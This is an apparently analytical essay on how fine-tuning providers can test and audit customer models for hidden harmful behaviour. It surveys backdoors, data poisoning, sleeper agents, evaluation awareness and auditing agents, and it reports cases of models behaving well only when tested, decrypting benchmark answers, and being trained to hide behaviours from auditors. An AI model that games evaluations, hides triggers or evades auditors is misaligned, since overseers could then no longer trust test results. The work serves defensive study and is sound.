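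But even if every test uses new prompts, an attacker could learn the test's usual topics, wording and system prompts from a few examples, then train a model to behave well only when it sees something similar. This is harder when the test population is more realistic and varied.

A good compromise would be for the provider to report which categories the model failed and show a few failures from a separate practice set that it never uses for scoring. This would give honest customers examples to learn from while keeping the scored prompts secret. The provider could give more detail to customers whose identity it has verified, and withhold examples in categories where a harmful answer would be dangerous to share.

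## Behavior that stays dormant under testing

An attacker can get past an acceptance test without knowing anything about its prompts by planting dormant behavior, which is harmful behavior that appears only under a trigger absent from the tests. The trigger could be a phrase, a style of writing or some feature of the setting in which the model runs. Security researchers call dormant behavior a backdoor when someone has planted it on purpose.

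### Four ways for a bad model to pass

A model with a dormant behavior may fail on nearly every prompt that contains the trigger and on almost no others, so anyone who knows the trigger can cause a failure at will. Nobody can do this with a model that has a low but ordinary failure rate. Such a model can pass testing by luck, but its users then encounter failures about as rarely as the testers would.

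A model can also pass a public benchmark because it has already seen the questions or their answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a web-search benchmark leak into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model taking the test can find them. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

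A model can behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, even if nobody trained it to do so. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves well only during tests, its bad behavior is dormant in the strict sense, but the trigger is real use and so is present in every real conversation.

| Why the bad model passed | Would more prompts of the same kind help? | What would reveal the problem |
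|---|---|---|
| Its failures are rare | Yes | A longer test |
| It learned the benchmark | No | New questions |
| It recognized the test | No | Prompts and settings like those in real use |
| Someone planted a rare trigger | Practically never | The trigger itself, or evidence from the training data or weights |

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car regulators met this problem before it arose in language models. In the United States, they measured a car's emissions in a laboratory by running it on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation to Volkswagen, software in the company's diesel cars used the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure to infer whether the car was being tested. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars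 emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

Regulators would not have found the discrepancy by repeating the laboratory test, because their measurements were correct for cars on rollers. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by loading measuring equipment into cars and driving them. One car, a Jetta, emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit. After the scandal, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests in normal driving conditions but did not reveal what they would be. The European Union has required road tests for new types of car since 2017.

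A fine-tuning provider can do the equivalent of a road test by running the model with the customer's own system prompt, tools and sampling settings, on prompts taken from real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT traffic. This should expose a model that behaves well only when a situation looks artificial. But road tests worked on Volkswagen's cars because every ordinary trip triggered the excess emissions. Realistic prompts are unlikely to expose a model that misbehaves only when it is given a secret phrase, because ordinary conversations would not contain that phrase.

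### Models that recognize tests unprompted

Language models have begun to respond to tests without anyone planting the response, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote deliberately. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and tells readers to weigh its results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation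 awareness.

Anthropic also looks in its models' internal activity for signs that they know they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, the internal readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, because a tester who knows only that 43% of the transcripts were affected cannot tell whether the measured failure rate is too high or too low.

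One small experiment suggests that testing can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

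In OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), the gap ran in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations in production. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. If that holds more widely, a test made up of blunt harmful requests may be especially unreliable, because its purpose is easy to guess.

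Providers that fine-tune open models have the same problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. For example, the reasoning output of DeepSeek's V4 Pro described a scenario as probably fictional. All of this evidence concerns models as their developers released them. A customer's fine-tuning might strengthen or weaken evaluation awareness, so a provider would have to measure it again.

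### The argument from finite tests

Testing in real conditions does little against a trigger that is also rare in real conditions. The argument that no practical amount of random testing can deal with such a trigger has four premises:

1. A black-box test, in which the tester sees only the model's answers, covers a finite number of inputs.
2. The author of a trigger can make it as improbable in the test population as they like.
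3. On every input without the trigger, the model can behave as well as a safe model.
4. Someone who knows the trigger can use it as often as they like.

A provider can test only a tiny fraction of the prompts a model could receive. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. A provider that ran a billion tests a second for a century would get through about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them.

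The second follows from multiplying probabilities. Suppose a trigger requires three unrelated details in the same prompt, each of which occurs in one prompt in 100,000. One prompt in 10¹⁵ then meets the condition. If q is that probability, the chance that at least one of n random tests meets it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≈ nq

The chance that a million tests include the trigger is 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. For a 95% chance of including it at least once, the provider would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ tests, which would cost $3 trillion at the earlier assumed price of a tenth of a cent each.

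If the third premise also holds, a clean test provides almost no evidence about whether the model has such a trigger. A provider that believes one job in 1,000 hides a trigger should lower that estimate by about a billionth of its value after a million tests without a failure. The same tests would practically rule out an ordinary failure rate of one in 10,000.

Because of the fourth premise, the failure rate on the test population doesn't determine how much harm the model can do. A million clean tests show, with 95% confidence, that this rate is below about three in a million, which is true of this model, whose rate is one in 10¹⁵. But if an attacker sends the trigger 1,000 times, the model may fail 1,000 times.

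A guided search beats a random one only if the model's answers hint at where to look. For instance, a weakness in chemistry may show up faintly in the answers to many chemistry questions before a tester finds the worst one. If the third premise holds exactly, there are no such hints, and testing is like guessing a password without being told which guesses are close. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models can behave that well away from their triggers.

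### Experiments with planted triggers

In the best-known experiment on dormant behavior, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to be helpful and harmless in general but to misbehave when the prompt contained a certain cue. Some of the models, for example, wrote secure code without the cue and put security flaws into their code with it. The researchers then applied standard safety training methods, including adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behavior and train the model to answer them properly.

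The conditional behavior survived, and it was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer on other prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. If a provider repairs a refused model by training it on the failures found in testing, the model could likewise pass the retest because its bad behavior has become better hidden.

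Those models are now nearly three years old. The researchers planted the behavior themselves, so a provider can't use the work to estimate how many customers would try this. Later work has shown that a cue can hide even misbehavior that isn't spelled out in the training data. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code only after a cue, the broad misalignment described earlier also appeared only after the cue.

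*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the evidence closest to a real acceptance test. The paper reproduces eight published attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using data in which each example looked harmless by itself. The resulting models got past the safeguards in place at the time. Egler and colleagues tested the models on the same 330 harmful instructions from Qi and colleagues and counted the harmful answers.

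The models looked relatively safe when asked questions plainly, but proved severely misaligned when the questions followed patterns in the training data, such as its system prompt. In one example from the paper, a model's rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 57%. A provider that allowed a rate of up to 5% would have served that model based on the plain test. The underlying questions were the same both times, so writing more of them would not have helped.

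### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Attackers who control the training can hide such behavior even better, at least in theory. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The researchers proved two theorems about whether the bank could detect this backdoor.

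In one method, the dishonest company adds the backdoor to a finished model using digital signatures, which only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model changes its decision when the input contains a valid signature. If secure signatures exist, no efficient algorithm that can only query the original and altered models will find any input on which they differ. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

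The other theorem covers an inspector who also has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even if the company also hands over the random numbers. The proof applies to two simple kinds of model, and for each it assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve. One problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The other is to find a group of points that are all connected to each other, hidden in a random network.

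Most of these conditions fail when a provider does the training itself and the customer only uploads a file:

| Condition in the theorems | Does it hold when the provider trains on a customer's file? |
|---|---|
| The attacker can alter the finished model | No |
| The inspector can only query the models | No, the provider also has the weights and the data |
| The attacker chooses the random numbers | No, if the provider generates them |
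| The model is one of two simple kinds | No |
| The inspector lacks the key and has limited computing power | Yes |

Some services let customers set the random seed. This gives a customer far less control than choosing every random number, and a provider can remove that control by drawing the seed itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested much the same remedy, in which whoever checks the training supplies the randomness. They also thought that an attacker who could only poison the data (slip harmful examples into it) would probably fail to make a backdoor undetectable in their strongest sense.

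The theorems become more relevant when the provider gives up control over training. A customer who writes the training loop may control the random numbers, and one who uploads finished weights controls everything. A provider that offers open models didn't train the base model itself. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can survive further training, so such a backdoor in the base model might remain after fine-tuning. A relative standard wouldn't help, because both models would have the backdoor.

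#### What poisoned data can and cannot hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a customer who can only supply training examples cannot plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn. The model has to learn from the examples which prompts contain the trigger. If it succeeds, anyone with the same number of representative prompts, labeled as triggered or not, could repeat the training and get a detector about as accurate as the model. Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion weights with two secret rules. For the learnable rule, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. For the rule designed to be cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

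Kaneko's theorem is less help to an acceptance tester than it sounds. A tester who would recognize the harmful answer can already check whether a given prompt is a trigger by sending it to the model. The difficulty is knowing which prompt to send, because a secret phrase is easy for a model to learn but practically impossible for a stranger to guess. The argument from finite tests therefore still holds. Kaneko similarly notes that access to the weights does not by itself supply examples of the trigger.

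### What an attacker cannot avoid

If a customer controls only the training file, the model must have learned any trigger from that file, where it may appear openly or in disguise. A provider, unlike an outsider, can take system prompts and odd patterns from the file and repeat its safety test with them. This is a strong reply to the argument from finite tests, which depends on the tester seeing only the model's answers. The provider can still miss an attack, though, because a few bad examples can be buried among thousands of good ones or written so that no single example looks wrong, and the AI auditor that Egler and colleagues built missed many attacks.

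Someone must also be able to use the trigger, which limits how rare it can be. Suppose a customer wants to harm ordinary users, who will include the trigger in a request only by accident, and the model receives a million requests a month. A trigger that appears in one request in 10¹⁵ would go off about once in 80 million years. To go off once a month, it would have to appear in one request in a million. The $3,000 test described earlier, with three million prompts, would have a 95% chance of including such a trigger at least once if the prompts came from the same traffic.

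An exception is a trigger that is absent today but common later, such as an event that has not happened yet. Tests run before the event would not activate the behavior, but every user might activate it afterwards. The provider can deal with this only by continuing to test the model while it is in service.

A very rare trigger is dangerous mainly if someone sends it deliberately, which requires a way to reach the model. Anyone can reach a public chatbot. To attack an internal booking assistant, an outsider might have to hide the trigger in an email that the assistant reads, and the trigger would have to survive any changes the customer's software makes to the text. Restricting access makes this harder, but it doesn't help when the attacker is the customer, who trained the model to get harmful answers and is entitled to use it. Filters on the model's answers still help then, unless the customer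 has also taught the model to disguise them.

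## Evidence from training data, weights and auditing agents

Inspecting the training file and weights can reveal problems that random prompts would almost never trigger, but it can also make a harmless model look suspicious.

### Reading the training file

Suppose a customer uploads 50,000 examples and a reviewer reads 500 of them, chosen at random. If r is the share of the file that the reviewer reads and b is the number of bad examples in it, the chance of finding at least one is about

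1 − (1 − r)ᵇ

Here r is 1%. If 500 examples are bad, the reviewer finds at least one about 99% of the time. If 50 are bad, the chance is about 39%, and if ten are bad, it is about 10%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 2,900 examples if 50 are bad and 12,900 if ten are. These figures hold only if the reviewer recognizes every bad example. A reviewer who recognized only half of them would find at least one in the file with 50 about 22% of the time.

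Reading a fixed number of examples becomes less effective as files grow. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a nearly constant number of bad examples was enough to poison even large models. If 100 were enough, a reviewer who read 500 random examples would have a 99% chance of finding at least one bad example in a file of 10,000, but only about a 10% chance in a file of 500,000.

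A language model can read the whole file instead. At a tenth of a cent per example, 50,000 examples would cost $50. That solves the sampling problem, but sometimes no single example is harmful. Egler and colleagues ran the datasets for their eight attacks through OpenAI's public moderation model, which flagged nothing in most of them. It flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a harmless public dataset. When one attack hid a few bad examples in HelpSteer, the model flagged some of the harmless examples but none of the bad ones. A provider that refused files with many flagged examples would have let most of the attacks through and might have refused HelpSteer.

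A fine-tuning file can be harmful because of what its examples have in common, even if each one looks harmless. A file can use innocent requests to teach a model to obey any request that has a certain form. It can also teach the model a code, so that harmful content never appears in readable text. In subliminal learning, a model picks up traits from data that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers written by a misaligned model.

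### An agent that investigates the job

To find patterns like these, Egler and colleagues built an auditing agent, an AI system that inspects the training data, questions the models and gives the fine-tuning job a risk score. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and could use up to six tools in any order:

- read single examples from the training file
- get a summary of the whole file from a smaller model, which reads it in chunks of 100 examples and copies out suspicious lines
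- send the same question to the base model and the fine-tuned model
- run a safety test with Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions
- run an adapted version of that test, for example with a system prompt taken from the training file
- write and run Python code, for example to decode an answer

An audit lasted about 20 steps and ended with a score from 0 to 10. The provider would refuse any model that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

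The researchers tested the agent on eight adversarial fine-tunes of OpenAI models. Two attacks used prompts that work as jailbreaks, two hid harmful content in codes, and the other four used emergent misalignment, a backdoor, subliminal learning, and a few bad examples among many harmless ones. The researchers also tested the agent on five benign fine-tunes, trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer, protein and disease data, Kashmiri text, and insecure code presented as educational. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, so each set was used in 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of benign ones.

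This table shows the share of adversarial audits that the agent flagged at three false positive rates, where a false positive is a benign model that scores above the threshold:

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
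| File, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| File, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| File, questions, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four tools and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| File and questions, ten audits combined | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Questioning the models was nearly useless on its own because the agent did not know what to ask. With the training file, it could form a hypothesis and test it. For example, it learned a code from a few examples, asked the fine-tuned model a harmful question in that code and decoded the harmful reply. The summary helped it find the few bad examples hidden among harmless ones, which it tended to miss without the summary. With the largest set of tools, the agent detected each attack in at least some audits, but it rarely detected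 subliminal learning.

In the ten-audit version, the agent audited each model ten times, and a second agent read the reports, investigated further and gave the final score. When the agents could only read the training file and question the models, this raised the detection rate with no false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. In a single audit, the agent can focus too much on one odd example, and the second agent could check such a suspicion against the nine other reports.

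#### What the 1% rests on

The main result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate, corresponds to 90 of the 160 adversarial audits and one of the 100 benign ones. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%, which is too narrow because the 100 benign audits covered only five models. Twenty audits of the Alpaca model measure how often the agent misjudges Alpaca, which is a poor guide to how it will judge the next customer's data. If all 20 audits of each model agreed, there would be only five independent results, and even five correct results would rule out only false positive rates above about 45%.

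The researchers also chose the threshold, a score of 9, using the same audits. Raising it to 10 would have removed the single false positive but cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. The comparison between tools is just as fragile. Adding Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, but the two sets of tools are almost equal at 5%. One or two high scores for benign models could account for most of the difference.

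#### Why harmless models scored high

Some of the false positives were partly justified. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. Qi and colleagues had found that training on Alpaca can weaken refusals. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because it judged that the data contained false medical information. With more tools, the agent became better at finding small weaknesses in benign models. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong auditor can jailbreak a model that nobody has tampered with.

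The provider therefore has to decide what the score is for. A high score for Alpaca is a mistake if the aim is to catch dishonest customers, but it may be right if the aim is to keep unsafe models out of service, because users are exposed to the harmful answers whatever the customer intended.

#### Cost and stronger auditors

An audit with the training file and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 to train each model. The ten-audit version would cost a little over $10. Audits with more tools take longer and cost more, but a provider could probably still afford one for every job.

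Detection also depends on which model does the auditing. With the training file and questions, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B gave benign models suitably low scores but could not get the adversarial ones to misbehave. Today's models are much more capable than any of these and should detect more attacks. They may also be better at getting harmless models to misbehave, so a provider that upgrades its auditor should measure its detection and false positive rates again.

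The published attacks may also have been easier to recognize than new ones would be. The backdoored model received some of the highest scores, and Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude had encountered descriptions of such models during its own training. An attacker could also write training data to mislead or distract the agent. The researchers' attempts to distract it failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

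### Comparing the weights

The difference between a model's old and new weights contains whatever it learned in fine-tuning, including any backdoor trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the simple example of a model that answers factual questions correctly unless a secret phrase makes it agree with the user's wrong guess.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for such additions by breaking the change in a weight matrix into separate parts:

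ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each part responds to one input pattern, vᵢ, by pushing the model's activations in one direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The strongest parts tend to correspond to the main things the model learned. The method keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer and measures how closely the model's activations align with them on ordinary traffic. It flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

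The latest of n ordinary inputs has a 1 in n chance of giving the highest value on a particular direction and the same chance of giving the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this upper bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs, though the actual rate can be much lower.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on 55 models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine setups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the answers given when the trigger was present. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words were also common in ordinary traffic. The false alarm rate stayed below 1% in all nine setups.

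These results are for monitoring a model in use. Before release, the method can reveal a backdoor only if the provider happens to run an input that contains the trigger. A flag means only that an input resembles something the model learned in fine-tuning. In one experiment, the method revealed that Qwen's developers had trained the model to use emoji. In a customer's booking assistant, the strongest directions may reflect the booking task, and a small backdoor may rank below the top 20.

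### Comparing internal activity

A provider can compare the base and fine-tuned models' activations (the numbers they compute internally while reading a text) instead of their weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both models on the first few words of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the differences. They translated the average difference into a list of related words. They also added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered, which made the model write text resembling its training data.

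An agent running on GPT-5 then used these clues to try to work out what each model had learned. The 33 test models had 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six played a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. With the clues and five questions, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models. Without the clues, the best agent did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

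Minder and colleagues warn that models like these are unrealistically easy to audit. Every training example shared one theme, so training left traces of that theme in how the model processed even unrelated text. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. When the data contained equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale, where 1 meant finding nothing correct. More realistic training for a professional field left weaker traces, and broad chat training left almost none.

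Knowing the theme is also less useful to a provider that can read the training file. The cat-loving model is an exception, because its file contained only numbers, yet the agent identified the preference without asking any questions. Egler and colleagues' agent had the most difficulty detecting subliminal learning attacks, so activation differences could be useful there. So far the evidence for this is one small model with a harmless preference.

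#### CANARY

A provider cares more about harm than about the theme of the training. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tries to separate harmful changes from changes of style with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. The method works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder once on the base model's activations.
2. Run 10 to 30 prompts from the customer's field through both models and subtract the activations.
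3. Pass each difference through the autoencoder and remove the features associated with style and formatting.
4. Square and add up what remains, then average this score over the prompts.

Parekh mixed harmful medical advice into harmless medical training data, at rates from 1% to 20%. In a Qwen model with half a billion weights, the scores separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly, even at 1%. A comparison method amplified the differences between the models and looked for harmful answers, but it found nothing when less than 7.5% of the data was harmful. Adding a harmless legal persona or random text at the same rates did not raise the scores.

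The usual measure is the chance that a contaminated case scores higher than a clean one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. With 5% contamination, three of the four base models reached at least 0.95 and the fourth reached about 0.82. All four had at most about two billion weights.

LoRA adapters of rank 4 are a bigger problem because they reduced the figure for the Qwen model to between 0.82 and 0.86. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a figure of 0.85 means detecting only about a fifth of contaminated models at a 1% false positive rate. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which even rank-1 adapters caused broad misbehavior, which casts doubt on Parekh's view that using small adapters to evade detection is self-defeating because they also limit how much harm an attacker can plant. In any case, honest customers often use adapters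 too.

Clean models may also vary more in practice than they did in the experiments. CANARY needs a clean fine-tuned model for comparison, which Parekh could make by leaving out the harmful advice. A provider that doesn't know which of a customer's examples are bad cannot do this and would have to use other customers' models, whose scores probably vary much more. The contaminated models also had no trigger, so the near-perfect result does not show that CANARY can detect a backdoor.

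#### A test of several methods on the same models

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weight, activation and output methods directly. They planted five backdoors in a Qwen model with four billion weights, training one of them in two ways. They then made a second version of each model, trained to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent, for a total of 12 models. Each method produced ranked lists of words that should describe what the model had learned. For example, if a model brought up whales when triggered, "whale" should rank near the top.

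The best method read words from the weight changes, and in 11 of the 12 models its first ten words included one related to the backdoor. Methods based on activations and outputs also worked well on the original models but did much worse on versions trained to evade detection. An attacker could evade the weight-based methods by rearranging the model's internal units without changing its behavior, so no single method resisted both kinds of evasion.

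Both evasions require control over the training process or the finished weights, so a service that lets customers write the training loop would need more than one method.

These rankings are not enough to detect a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for, but a provider would have to notice it among many irrelevant ones. The researchers also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method had seemed to find triggers, but it ranked them just as highly in the controls, so it was finding text the model had learned to recognize, whether or not that text caused harm.

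### Searching for the trigger itself

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is designed to recover a backdoor's trigger from the fine-tuned weights, without the training file or the base model. It relies on a backdoored model's tendency to memorize its poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and samples continuations under 510 different settings. The model often outputs text from its training data, including the trigger.

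The scanner then looks for fragments that recur in this text and puts them in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become more predictable, and they differ greatly from its normal ones.

The scanner can sometimes find a backdoor without the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Backdoors can therefore be easier to find than the argument from finite tests implies, because that argument depends on the model behaving perfectly on every input without the full trigger.

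According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had up to 14 billion weights. A fixed output, such as one sentence repeated whenever the trigger appears, is about the easiest behavior to recognize. Bullwinkel and colleagues found weaker signs in models that wrote insecure code when triggered, because the rest of the prompt still affected the answer. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context or that an attacker has trained the model to recognize very precisely.

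*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases or themes close to the trigger in two published backdoored models. None of the prompts activated the backdoor, so an auditor would have a useful clue but would still need to find the trigger itself.

Microsoft presents the scanner research as groundwork for checking open-weight models, which is the most sensible use for it. A provider that has the customer's training file can search it directly for recurring fragments and try them on the model. The scanner could be more useful for the open base model, whose training data the provider may never have seen.

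### Models trained to keep a secret

An attacker might also train a model not to reveal its behavior to an auditor. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favoring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned the behavior from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods.

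An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent found the behavior in 35.5% of investigations. The best extra tool, which had another model write many unfinished texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with some models but were less effective overall.

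One reason is that the agent often used its tools badly. One tool had the target model continue plain text. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it never used this tool in two thirds of investigations. It also followed false leads, such as a model confessing to misbehavior it did not have. Better instructions or a stronger agent might reduce these problems.

The agent had the least success with the models most relevant to fine-tuning services. These models had learned from example conversations, the kind of data customers usually upload, and had then received the stronger training against confessing. The agent's success rate on them averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

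Other parts of the experiment made the agent's task easier than a provider's. Many of the behaviors appeared in ordinary conversation, and the agent was told that every model had a hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviors planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. But the agent did not have the training data, which was the most useful single source in Egler and colleagues' tests.

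### Too few harmless models

Each of these studies leaves a provider uncertain about how often it would wrongly accuse an honest customer:

| Method | What it needs | Harmful or altered models tested | Harmless models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egler and colleagues' agent | Training file, both models | 8 | 5 |
| Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor | Both sets of weights, live traffic | 55 | False alarms measured on inputs, not models |
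| Minder and colleagues' activation differences | Both sets of weights, random text | 33 | No false positive rate reported |
| Parekh's CANARY | Both sets of weights, prompts from the field, a clean model for comparison | Four base models at various contamination rates | Clean runs and two harmless changes |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues' word lists | Both sets of weights | 12 | A control for each backdoor |
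| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Fine-tuned weights | 41 | 13 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues' agent | Conversation, plus weights for some tools | 56 | None |

The scanner's 13 clean results rule out only false positive rates above about 21%. To show with 95% confidence that a method wrongly flags fewer than 1% of customers' models, a researcher would need to test it on 299 different harmless models without a false alarm. At Egler and colleagues' average training cost, training those models would cost about $36,000.

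A large provider already has thousands of customer models. It could audit 299 of these, chosen at random, for about $300, and have people investigate every model the agent flagged. Some flagged models might be harmful, and the investigators could miss a well-hidden trigger. But the test would cover the variety of data that honest customers upload, which five public datasets cannot.

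## From evidence to a serving decision

After testing and auditing a model, a provider has a count of failures and perhaps a risk score. To decide whether to serve the model, it also needs to know how common bad models are and how much harm it would do to serve a bad one or reject a good one.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let π be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model is unacceptable. The provider should refuse the model when

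π × (cost of serving an unacceptable model) > (1 − π) × (cost of refusing an acceptable model)

If an unacceptable model does $200,000 of harm on average and a wrongful refusal costs the customer $10,000, the provider should refuse any model for which π is above 10,000/210,000, or 4.8%. The examples below also use these invented amounts.

The cost of serving an unacceptable model has to include harm to users and third parties. If the provider counted only its own losses, say $20,000, it would serve models with up to a 33% chance of being unacceptable.

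After a test, Bayes' rule updates π by multiplying the odds that the model is bad by the ratio of the result's probability for a bad model to its probability for a good one. The 465-prompt plan rejects 90.4% of models with a 2% failure rate and 3.1% of models with a 0.5% rate, so a failed test multiplies the odds by about 29. If one model in ten is bad, a model that fails has a 76% chance of being bad. If only one in 1,000 is bad, the chance is 2.8%, and the provider should serve the model despite the failure. In practice, testing again would be better, because a second failure on new prompts would raise the chance to 46%.

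### Why most flags are wrong

The same arithmetic applies to attacks. Suppose customers submit 100,000 jobs a year and 100 of them are malicious. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, measured on eight attacks and five harmless models. At those rates, it would catch about 56 malicious jobs, miss 44 and flag 999 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

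The result depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Malicious jobs per 100,000 | Caught | Innocent jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 56 | 999 | 5.3% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 5,620 | 900 | 86% |

Better detection alone would not help much. With 100 malicious jobs, if an agent caught all of them at the same false positive rate, still only 9% of its flags would be correct. Halving the false positive rate instead would raise the share to 10%.

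The version of the agent that combined ten audits caught 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, but the experiment included only five harmless models, too few to rule out thousands of false flags a year.

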